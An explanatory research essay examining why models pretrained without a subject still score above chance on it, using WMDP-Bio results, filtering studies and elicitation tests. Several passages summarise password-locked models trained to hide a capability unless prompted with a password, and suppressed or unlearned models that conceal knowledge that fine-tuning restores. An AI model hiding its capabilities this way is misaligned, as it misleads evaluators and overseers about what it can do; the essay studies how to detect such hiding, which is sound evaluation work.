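# Why a language model that was never trained on a subject is not a clean zero-knowledge baseline

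## What the never-learned baseline is for

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or answers exam questions in a fixed format. Scores on a subject often rise after fine-tuning, which can happen for two reasons. The model may have already learned the subject in pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought out that knowledge. Researchers call this elicitation. Or fine-tuning may have taught the model something it had not learned in pretraining.

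Before any fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability and a model without that ability can give equally bad answers, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. In both cases, more training data improves the score. So researchers use a comparison model whose training history they control. They remove material about the facts or skills in question (the target knowledge) from the pretraining data, then pretrain a new model, called a filtered model, from scratch on the rest. The unfiltered model is trained the same way on the full data. A filtered model is called a never-learned baseline when it is used to show how a model without the target knowledge behaves.

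The boundary between elicitation and new learning is partly a matter of definition. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) draws it at what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts. Training elicits a capability when it makes reachable answers more frequent, and creates one when it brings unreachable answers within reach. The paper's mathematics shows why a big jump in score is weak evidence that training created a capability. In a common form of fine-tuning, the model is given a reward R for good answers and penalised, with strength β, for drifting from its pretrained behaviour. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer that the pretrained model gave 1% of the time therefore overtakes one that it gave 50% of the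 time once its reward advantage exceeds β × ln 50, or about 3.9β. If the rarer answer is the right one, the result on a test that records only the most likely answer would switch from wrong to right at that point, although the pretrained model already gave the right answer about once in a hundred tries.

The distinction matters a good deal in research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and then fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. The strong student consistently beat its supervisor. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

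performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after fine-tuning on correct labels. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's score and the ceiling. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged confident predictions.

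Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision works by elicitation. A strong pretrained model should already represent the task well, so the weak supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. But the recovered gap is a ratio of scores, and a student that learned the task from its supervisor could produce the same ratio. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) divides the student's gains into elicited knowledge and knowledge that the supervisor contributed. On the examples used for training, mean accuracy was 0.59 for the supervisor's contribution and 0.56 for elicitation. Some of that is presumably the student copying labels it had just seen, but the result does not look like pure elicitation. New learning is also possible in theory. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses weak-to-strong generalization with a strong student that starts from random weights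 and so has no prior knowledge to elicit. A student pretrained without the subject would help separate the two explanations in practice, because whatever it gained from the same weak labels could not be a memory of that subject.

Safety is a more immediate reason to care. *Bits That Count* notes that a model that has a dangerous skill but hasn't met the right prompt poses a different risk from one that lacks the skill, because someone with few resources could unlock a skill that is already there. The resources needed may be very small. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

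### Two known cases and a cutoff between them

An elicitation test is meant to distinguish elicitation from new learning. A typical test fine-tunes the model on a few examples that do not contain the answers to the test questions, then measures how much the score rises. A large rise suggests that the model already had the answers, since the examples could not have supplied them. To decide how large a rise should count, researchers need models for which they already know the right verdict.

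One such case is a suppressed model, which learned the target and was then trained not to show it. The standard example comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one. The locked model was known to have the skill, so any method that failed to bring it out had failed at elicitation. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it took a few hundred examples.

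If a test is calibrated only on locked models, however, a procedure that returned "elicited" for every model would get all of them right. Fine-tuning also raises scores for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Donoway and colleagues describe how a model first learns the expected answer format, which is quick and easy, and only later gains any real skill. A model that never learned the target will show this early gain too. The never-learned baseline measures how much improvement the test produces when there is nothing to elicit.

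Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran both cases side by side with a harmless subject, the Korean language. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained a copy of the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. By its behaviour the copy now looked like a model that had never read Korean. When the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean text for 500 steps, the copy improved far faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned from the same English-only outputs, picked up Korean at about the English-only model's pace. Identical behaviour on the surface had concealed a difference in history, and a little training exposed it. (How much target text a model needs to catch up with its unfiltered twin, its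 relearning budget, is a measure with difficulties of its own.)

The experimenter then sets a threshold between the two results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small amount of fine-tuning raises the suppressed model's score by 40 points and the never-learned baseline's by 6. A cutoff halfway between them is 23 points, so a model of unknown history that gains 30 counts as having had the knowledge. Now suppose the filter missed some target material, so the baseline already knew some of the subject and gained 26 points. The cutoff rises to 33, and the same model now counts as never having learned the subject. A contaminated baseline therefore makes hidden knowledge harder to detect. A baseline that lost some general ability along with the target knowledge might gain too little, which would lower the cutoff and allow new learning to be mistaken for elicitation.

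The suppressed end of the scale can also shift. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. They also warn that the skills they hid may be unusually easy to bring out, because they first trained the models specifically in those skills. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced another way to train models with password-protected skills, which gives experimenters a second kind of suppressed model to calibrate on.

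A cutoff that works for one subject can also fail for another. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that underwent "unlearning" (training intended to erase part of what a model learned) with ones retrained without the data to be erased. After the same brief relearning, every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on a set of handwritten digits but more on a set of celebrity faces. These were single runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a cutoff fitted to the faces would have given the wrong result on the digits.

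Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that may leave more room for error. Before the model trains on each example, they record its error in predicting the answer. They subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples, then add up the differences over the training set. The total, which they call excess description length, estimates how many bits of generally useful information the training put into the model. They also tested when methods that train only a small set of parameters fall behind full fine-tuning. This happened at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation and at 1 bit or more for teaching. In another experiment, they moved a task from one regime to the other by teaching the model multiplication beforehand, which cut the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to prior knowledge,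 but it also means that a baseline with partly relevant knowledge could fall anywhere between the two regimes.

### A pretrained model with one subject missing

A randomly initialised network, one whose parameters still have their random starting values, is a poor zero-knowledge baseline because it cannot read the questions. It would score at chance level, 25% on four-option questions. If it improved under fine-tuning, it would be learning English, the exam format and the subject all at once, and nobody could tell how much of the training went into the subject. Comparing it with a pretrained model would mostly measure the value of knowing a language.

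A never-learned baseline is a model pretrained without one subject. Examples include the English-only model of Lee and colleagues and the model in their arithmetic experiment that was trained on addition and subtraction but never on multiplication or division. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. All these models can read a question on the missing subject and make a sensible attempt at it. That ability makes them useful for comparison, but it also keeps them from scoring zero.

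Deleting the subject from the unfiltered model would be much cheaper than pretraining a second model, but current methods can't do it reliably. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method it tried, when the knowledge came from pretraining and the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Such methods produce a suppressed model, which belongs at the opposite end of the calibration from the never-learned baseline.

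### The ideal baseline and the one that retraining delivers

The ideal baseline would match the unfiltered model in everything except the target knowledge. It would read and reason as well and have as much knowledge of every other subject, so any difference between the two in an elicitation test would come from the target knowledge.

Nobody can build this directly. Retraining produces a model trained on different data. Lee and colleagues define their gold standard, which they call an oracle, as a model trained on the original data after perfect removal of everything directly related to the unwanted ability. Even with a perfect filter, the experimenter would have to decide whether and how to replace the removed text. The Korean experiment didn't replace it, so the English-only model trained on 1 billion tokens (word fragments) while its bilingual counterpart trained on 2 billion. In the arithmetic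 experiment, extra English text replaced the missing multiplication and division, which kept the amount of training equal but gave the baseline more English. O'Brien and colleagues also matched the total, by running their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data. An experimenter can hold the quantity of training fixed or the rest of the data fixed, but not both. The side effects are probably small in some cases, but that needs measuring.

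A second gap is between lacking data and lacking an ability. The habit of treating the retrained model as the truth comes largely from research on unlearning, where matching that model is still the usual goal. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026), for example, ranks methods by how close they come to the retrained model. This makes sense for privacy. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the right standard is a model that never saw the records, whatever it can guess about the person. Questions about capabilities are different. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained without the data, "namely producing the outputs that are uninformative or irrelevant" when asked about the deleted material. But a model retrained without the data won't necessarily produce such outputs. A model that has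 never seen a multiplication problem might still work out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes.

An experimenter can document the removal of data, but it is much harder to establish that the resulting model lacks an ability, because that is a claim about everything the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. By this standard, a prompt may ask a model to translate French words like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. They add that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because a better prompt may always turn up. Li and Liu's definition raises much the same difficulty, since what counts as reachable depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

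### Bookkeeping for a score

It helps to split a filtered model's score on the target into parts:

observed score = chance level + test-taking skill + transfer + leakage + help from the prompt

Chance level is the score from random guessing. Test-taking skill is what the model gains from the form of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their main multiple-choice biology test, 21 points above chance, without using any biology. Transfer is ability on the target gained from learning other subjects, as with the sum of four sixes. Leakage is what the model learned from target material that the filter missed. Help from the prompt is whatever the question itself, its worked examples or an attached passage supplies. The residual score is everything above chance level. General ability has no separate term because it affects every term. For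 example, a model that reads better gets more out of an attached passage, and one that reasons better transfers more from neighbouring subjects.

The equation is only an accounting aid, because its terms interact. Take a four-option question on which test-taking skill alone would rule out one wrong answer. Guessing among the remaining three gives 33.3%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points over chance. Suppose a little leaked knowledge alone would rule out a different wrong answer, for the same gain. Adding both gains to the 25% chance score gives 41.7%, but a model with both advantages chooses between two options and scores 50%. If both advantages rule out the same option, the score stays at 33.3% and the sum is too high. The size of each term therefore depends on which others are present, and an experiment that removes one source of help measures its contribution only in that setting. A term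 can also be negative, for example when a model favors long answers and the wrong options happen to be the longest.

Subtracting the filtered model's score from the unfiltered model's rarely gives the share of answers the unfiltered model knows, because other sources of correct answers, such as guessing tricks, add nothing on questions it can already answer from knowledge. A simple correction assumes that the unfiltered model knows a fraction k of the answers and does as well as the baseline score b on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b)/(1 − b). If the unfiltered model scores 70% and the filtered one 40%, k is 50%, whereas plain subtraction gives 30 points. Someone who assumed the baseline was at chance, and used 25% instead of the measured 40%, would get 60%, and so would count an extra tenth of all the questions as known when the model was getting them right by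 other means.

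## What filtered models still score on the removed subject

The most detailed measurements of a never-learned baseline come from the biology experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and several others on filtered versions of the same data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens from a general web collection, then 50 billion from a second mixture. Half of that mixture was web pages, and the rest was mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The models had the same architecture and training settings, so any difference in score should come from the data or from random variation between training runs.

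The test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 four-option questions on knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The filters started from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.42% of the web collection and 9.36% of the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web collection the same way, but it dropped only 4.96% of the final mixture because a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents first.

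O'Brien and colleagues report scores on the full test and on several subsets. Three other models all answered the "shortcut" questions correctly from the options alone, and the "robust" questions are the rest. In the cloze version, the model never sees the options side by side.

| Model | All questions (1,273) | Shortcut (405) | Robust (868) | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
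| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |

Chance level is 25% in every column. On the robust questions, the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that survives strong filtering is

(34.68 − 25) / (43.20 − 25) = 9.68 / 18.20 ≈ 53%

On the full test, the model kept 54% of its advantage over guessing, even though filtering had removed almost a tenth of its documents, chosen for their connection to this subject.

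Some of this could be sampling error. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 34.68% on 868 questions. That gives a 95% interval of roughly 31.5% to 37.8%, so sampling error doesn't explain the residual score. The 53% is much less certain because its numerator and denominator both have sampling error. Its 95% interval is about 33% to 73% if the two errors are independent, and probably somewhat narrower because both models answered the same questions. The 0.8-point gap between the strong and weak filters on the robust questions is well within sampling error.

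None of this covers variation between training runs, but four models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with different combinations of strong and weak filtering offer a rough check. All four scored between 34% and 37% on the robust questions. (That comparison lists slightly different scores for the two models used above, 35.37% and 42.97%, which would raise the surviving share to 58%.) In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues describe their best filtered models as scoring "near-random chance", which fits the cloze column but not the multiple-choice ones.

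### Answering without the question

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, which is higher than either filtered model. The models evidently didn't make full use of the most obvious cue in the test. The existence of a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it, and subtracting 46 points from a filtered model's score doesn't show how well the model would do without the shortcut.

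To find exploitable questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's score was higher than the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model's score with the question included. Llama 3.3 probably had not memorised the answers, since its reported training data end in December 2023 and the benchmark came out in March 2024.

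Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, also tested four language models on three popular benchmarks, showing them the answer options but not the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored significantly higher than a rule that always picks the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 points. To check for memorisation, the researchers kept the question but left the options blank or made them all identical, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could succeed. Scores on this check were barely higher than the rule's.

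Balepur and colleagues then had the models judge each option on its own. In several cases this recovered only part of the options-only score, which suggests that the models were also comparing options with one another. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, for instance, the even one stands out. Some models could also infer the missing question from the options. When asked to guess the question and then answer it, these models did about as well as with the options alone. The researchers examined 43 cases in which one model had picked the right answer this way and its invented question was answerable from the options. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original.

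Reconstructing a question from its answer options takes some knowledge of the subject, and so does noticing that only one of four statements about viruses is true. An options-only score on a biology test therefore partly measures biology knowledge. The WMDP-Bio results support this, since strong filtering lowered scores by 24 points on the shortcut questions and only 8.5 on the robust ones. If the shortcut questions depended purely on guessing tricks, removing biology text should have made little difference to them, so the name "shortcut" is misleading.

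The robust subset has the opposite problem, because some shortcuts remain in it. A question was excluded only if all three models got it right. That happened on 405 questions, or 32% of the test, against the 14% one would expect if their successes were independent, so the models must have been responding to many of the same cues or facts. But a question that two of them could guess stayed in. The published totals are enough to work out how the three did on the remaining 868 questions, still without seeing them:

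- Llama 3.3 70B: (696 − 405) / 868 = 33.5%
- Llama 4 Scout: (654 − 405) / 868 = 28.7%
- OLMo 2 32B: (638 − 405) / 868 = 26.8%

The best of these scores is within about a point of the 34.68% that the strongly filtered model got with the question visible. If anything, the figures are too low, because the exclusion rule removed only questions that these models had answered correctly. They show that a model can score about 34% on the "robust" questions without reading them, but not that the filtered model got its score by guessing. Llama 3.3 is ten times larger than the filtered model, and Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tend to do better from options alone.

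A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtered models by training them on biology papers that another language model had rewritten to be false. This training often raised the models' scores, although the false papers should not have taught correct answers unless the rewriting left some true statements in place. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. If so, a multiple-choice score can rise without the model learning any correct facts about the subject.

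### Hiding the options

The cloze version takes away the side-by-side comparison. The model sees only the question, and the researchers compute how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Long answers would lose automatically under this scheme, since every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. The score is therefore an average over the answer's tokens:

score(answer) = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ log p(token | question and preceding tokens)

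Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has four tokens with probability 0.4 each. The first is more probable as a whole (0.10 against 0.026), but the second has the higher average log probability per token (−0.92 against −1.15), so it counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

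On the remaining 1,076 questions, the strongly filtered model scored 24.44% and the weakly filtered one 26.77%. With a standard error of about 1.3 points, neither score is distinguishable from guessing. Either model's true accuracy could still be slightly above chance, since even the strongly filtered model's 95% interval extends up to about 27%.

Cloze misses some real knowledge, so it does not give a true floor, and multiple-choice scores above 25% may reflect more than test-taking skill. A person may recognise the right answer in a list without being able to think of its exact wording, and a model can likewise have learned a fact but assign a higher probability to another phrase. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not filtered for this subject, scored 64.63% on the robust questions and 46.28% on cloze. Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model by 9 points on the robust questions,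 but the two tied on cloze.

This loss of sensitivity probably doesn't fully explain the strongly filtered model's chance-level cloze score. The unfiltered model scored 18.2 points above chance on the robust questions and 11.3 above on cloze, about 62% as much. If the strongly filtered model's 9.7 points had shrunk in the same proportion, 6 would have remained, for a cloze score of about 31%. It actually scored 24.44%, a gap too large to plausibly be sampling error. The two question sets overlap but aren't identical, and knowledge may not shrink proportionally. Still, it looks as if much of the filtered model's remaining above-chance performance on multiple choice depended on seeing the options.

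Partial knowledge could also help only when the answer options are shown together. A model with general knowledge of biology might rule out one option as absurd and another as contradicting a fact it learned, then guess between the other two. That knowledge may not be enough to rank the right answer first when the model scores each answer separately. Chance-level cloze results therefore make it unlikely that the filtered model can reproduce many specific answers, but they don't rule out weaker knowledge that helps with elimination.

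### Each format has its own floor

The conflict between the formats is smaller than it looks. The earlier correction for guessing, k = (s − b)/(1 − b), estimates the share of answers that the unfiltered model knows. With the strongly filtered model as the baseline, the robust questions give

k = (0.4320 − 0.3468) / (1 − 0.3468) ≈ 13%

and cloze gives

k = (0.3634 − 0.2444) / (1 − 0.2444) ≈ 16%

The multiple-choice and cloze estimates of what the unfiltered model learned from the removed text agree to within sampling error, provided that each score is compared with the floor for its own format. The two floors are about 10 points apart. If chance level replaces both baselines, the estimates become 24% and 15%. Subtracting the cleaner-looking cloze floor from a multiple-choice score would nearly double the estimate.

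So the right floor for an elicitation test is the filtered model's score in the test's own format, not the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This is further training that scrambles a model's internal activations when a chosen subject comes up. The suppressed model scored lower on the robust questions than the filtered models, although it had learned the biology and they had not. Its score recovered rapidly after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, while the filtered models did not improve. A tester who used 25% as the floor would have judged the suppressed model to be the more ignorant one. When a model scores well below one that never learned the subject, something may be interfering with knowledge it has.

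### Other filtering experiments

Filtering experiments at Anthropic also left a large residual. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained filtered and unfiltered models in pairs. They kept the number of training examples equal within each pair by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a reported error of ±0.4. The researchers describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they measure from chance level:

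(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67% remaining

Two thirds of the above-chance score survived, give or take about 6 points, but the share of target knowledge that survived may be smaller, because some of both models' scores may come from test-taking skill. The unfiltered model was less than 9 points above chance, so even a modest amount of this skill changes the estimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it gave both models 4 points. The filter would then have cut the rest of the score from 4.7 points to 1.8, a drop of 62%. If the skill was worth 5.8 points, the filter removed all of the target knowledge. The same two accuracies are therefore compatible with a filter that mostly failed and one that completely succeeded, depending on how many points came from test-taking skill. Chen and colleagues picked a filtering threshold that caused no significant loss on any of their harmless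 tests, which is sensible for a safety measure but doesn't ensure a clean baseline.

Filtered models don't always score well above chance on multiple-choice tests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases. With both kinds of filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Before testing, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on 122,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice questions from other sources, so the format was familiar. Perhaps these exams contain fewer cues than WMDP-Bio, or perhaps models this small are worse at finding them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the 35% floor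 on WMDP-Bio may not hold for other tests or model sizes.

Rathi and Radford also had their models answer common health questions in their own words, with another language model grading the answers. Removing medical words and phrases cut correctness by a factor of 10 or more compared with the unfiltered model. Removing whole documents reduced it less, even though both methods had brought both exam scores down to around chance. The free-response test therefore revealed a difference that the exam scores had not. Free-response scores also have no 25% guessing baseline to subtract, although a lenient grader could keep them above zero by giving credit for vague answers.

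### One score, several possible causes

Some WMDP questions may not belong to the subject that a filter removes. *SHRED* (2026) took the longer words in each correct answer and looked for them in the texts supplied with the benchmark as examples of what to remove. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that deleting those texts shouldn't be expected to push scores down to 25%. The evidence is much stronger for cybersecurity, where *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) also notes that the material mixes dangerous knowledge with benign computing. For biology, the match rate is too high and the method too crude to tell how many questions fall outside the target.

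*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) warns of a different bias. Many of its biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data, so the questions may over-represent memorised facts. A filter that removes such papers should sharply lower a model's score on those questions, and its remaining correct answers may be disproportionately on questions drawn from other sources.

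The score alone doesn't show where a filtered model's correct answers come from. On a four-option test, a model that knows 13% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will average about 34.7%. So will a model that knows no answers outright but can rule out one wrong option on every question and a second on one question in twelve. The first pattern might come from a few hundred papers that slipped past the filter, and the second from school biology or an eye for badly written options. A better filter would lower the first model's score but not the second's, which is already the score of a model that never saw the target material.

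## Ability that carries over from neighbouring subjects

A model can answer some questions on a subject it was never trained on, because the subject shares facts and vocabulary with others. For example, a model trained without any texts about beekeeping may still infer what an apiary is, because its training data includes the facts that honeybees belong to the genus *Apis* and that an aviary is a place for keeping birds.

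General skills help too. Some questions about bees, for example, take only arithmetic to answer. If a colony needs 20 kilograms of food for the winter and has 12, and each litre of sugar syrup adds 0.8 kilograms, the beekeeper must supply (20 − 12) / 0.8 = 10 litres.

The model may also infer facts from scattered hints. Even if no remaining page states when beekeepers harvest honey, hundreds of market notices may advertise the new season's honey in August. A single notice could be an exception, but a model trained on all of them might learn that the harvest comes in late summer. The answer may then be in the model's weights before anyone asks, whereas the model can do the syrup calculation when asked.

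All of this is transfer, which is easy to confuse with leakage. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, had some basic ability in French. Those documents contained occasional snippets of French, so the ability had a source in the data even though it appeared not to.

### Biology without the biology articles

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared a weak filter with a strict one. They pretrained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier to give each article a single label. The weak filter removed only biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so text from the remaining articles replaced what was removed.

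The researchers measured prediction error on held-out articles. Error on the removed subject is called forget loss, and error on everything else is called retain loss. Raw losses are hard to interpret, so they also trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = α × C^(−β)

Here C is the computation used in training, and α and β are fitted constants. Solving for C at a filtered model's loss gives the computation that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table compares this with the computation used in the full training run.

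| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% less | 67% less |
| General knowledge | 10% more | 15% more |

On biology, the weakly filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation, and the strictly filtered model did as well as one trained with 4%. Shilov and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of the parameter count. The two filtered models thus performed like unfiltered models with roughly 57 million and 51 million parameters (254 × √0.05 and 254 × √0.04).

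The gap between the two filters is an unreliable measure of how much biology a model gets from neighbouring subjects. On the fitted curve, the weak filter raised the logarithm of the biology loss by β × ln(1/0.05), or 3.00β, and the strict filter raised it by β × ln(1/0.04), or 3.22β. Removing the neighbouring subjects as well therefore accounts for about 7% of the strict filter's effect, whatever the value of β. But the published percentages are rounded, so the true share could be from almost nothing to about 13%.

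Even this small gap may not be transfer. Half of an article labelled "medicine" can be about the bacterium that causes an infection. Shilov and colleagues chose the three extra categories because they were the most likely to contain biology, so the strict filter removed stray biology along with real medicine and chemistry. That would make the gap too large as a measure of transfer. But the strictly filtered model was also trained on more text about culture, geography and history, which replaced the removed articles. This may have made it slightly better at predicting English prose of any kind, including the ordinary sentences in a biology article, which would make the gap too small.

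Another result in the same paper suggests that stray biology explains a good part of the gap. Shilov and colleagues also tested a method called Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small part of the network for the target subject. Articles labelled as biology can change only that part, and the researchers delete it after training. The resulting model kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the strictly filtered model (a 38% computation penalty against 67%), yet it was worse at biology (99% against 96%). If the help with biology came from knowledge of chemistry and medicine, the model that kept more of that knowledge should have done better. But the deleted part may also have held general knowledge that biology depends on, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

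Training a third filtered model on the medicine, chemistry and environment articles, with only their biology passages removed, could show whether the help comes from the neighbouring subjects themselves or from those passages. It comes from the subjects if the model's biology loss stays near the weakly filtered model's, and from the passages if the loss rises to the strictly filtered model's level.

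The middle row of the table offers some evidence of the reverse, that learning biology helps with neighbouring subjects. The weak filter removed no articles labelled medicine, chemistry or environment, but the model still got worse at predicting them, even as it improved on general knowledge. However, articles labelled "biology" presumably contain some medicine, which the filter would have removed too.

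These results do not measure the transfer that both filtered models kept. Wikipedia's articles on food, physics and farming stayed in the data, and much of any biology article is plain English. The models were also too small to test meaningfully on exam questions like those in WMDP. A larger model that can reason from chemistry to an answer in biology might gain much more from neighbouring subjects than the 7% share of the change in loss suggests.

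### Recognising medicine without knowing it

Filtered models can also recognise a subject that they perform poorly on. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to label tokens as medical or non-medical. The probe worked almost as well on models trained without medical text as on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

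A second test suggests that this result doesn't reflect surviving medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish research papers on neurology from those on infectious disease. On this test, models whose training had skipped individual medical tokens did substantially worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect that these models mainly separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Similarly, someone who reads no Hungarian can tell that a page isn't in English without knowing what it is about.

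Models trained with whole medical documents removed did better on the second test than those trained with token filtering, probably because the remaining documents still contained many medical words. The comparison between branches of medicine used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so the weakness might also shrink in larger models. A probe learns from labelled examples, so its success shows that the model's activations contain a usable difference between medical and other text, but not that the model can answer a medical question.

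This matters for elicitation tests because a model can use that difference to learn a new behaviour. Rathi and Radford trained chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained on text with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse other requests notably more often. An experimenter who treated quick learning of a subject-wide behaviour as a sign of prior knowledge would wrongly conclude that this model knew medicine, so elicitation tests have to measure specific facts or skills.

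### General skill and hacking

Hacking depends heavily on programming, so general programming skill may carry over to it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights publicly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

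The released model therefore made most of the improvement without the removed material:

(81 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, but kept general coding. A model that gets much better at reading code, using software tools and carrying out long plans may also get better at finding and exploiting flaws.

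Leakage could produce the same numbers, because security knowledge appears throughout ordinary programming material. A bug report may describe how a program fails on an unexpected input, and the accompanying fix shows which line was at fault. A filter aimed at cyberattacks could easily leave thousands of such pages in place, and it isn't clear whether they should count as missed target material or as legitimate programming lessons.

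Kimi K3.1 Pro also had a head start. Constantin describes it as building on K3 with much more training, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in later training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so the extra reinforcement learning may have elicited hacking knowledge that the base model already had. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore not a filtered model pretrained from scratch, and 81% is not a baseline for a model that never learned the subject. The 9.5-point difference estimates what the removed material added to a model that had all the other advantages.

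Some evidence also suggests that transfer isn't automatic. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Building a very large general model evidently isn't enough to produce full hacking skill. But K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, so K3's weakness doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from better general skills.

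### Facts inferred from scattered hints

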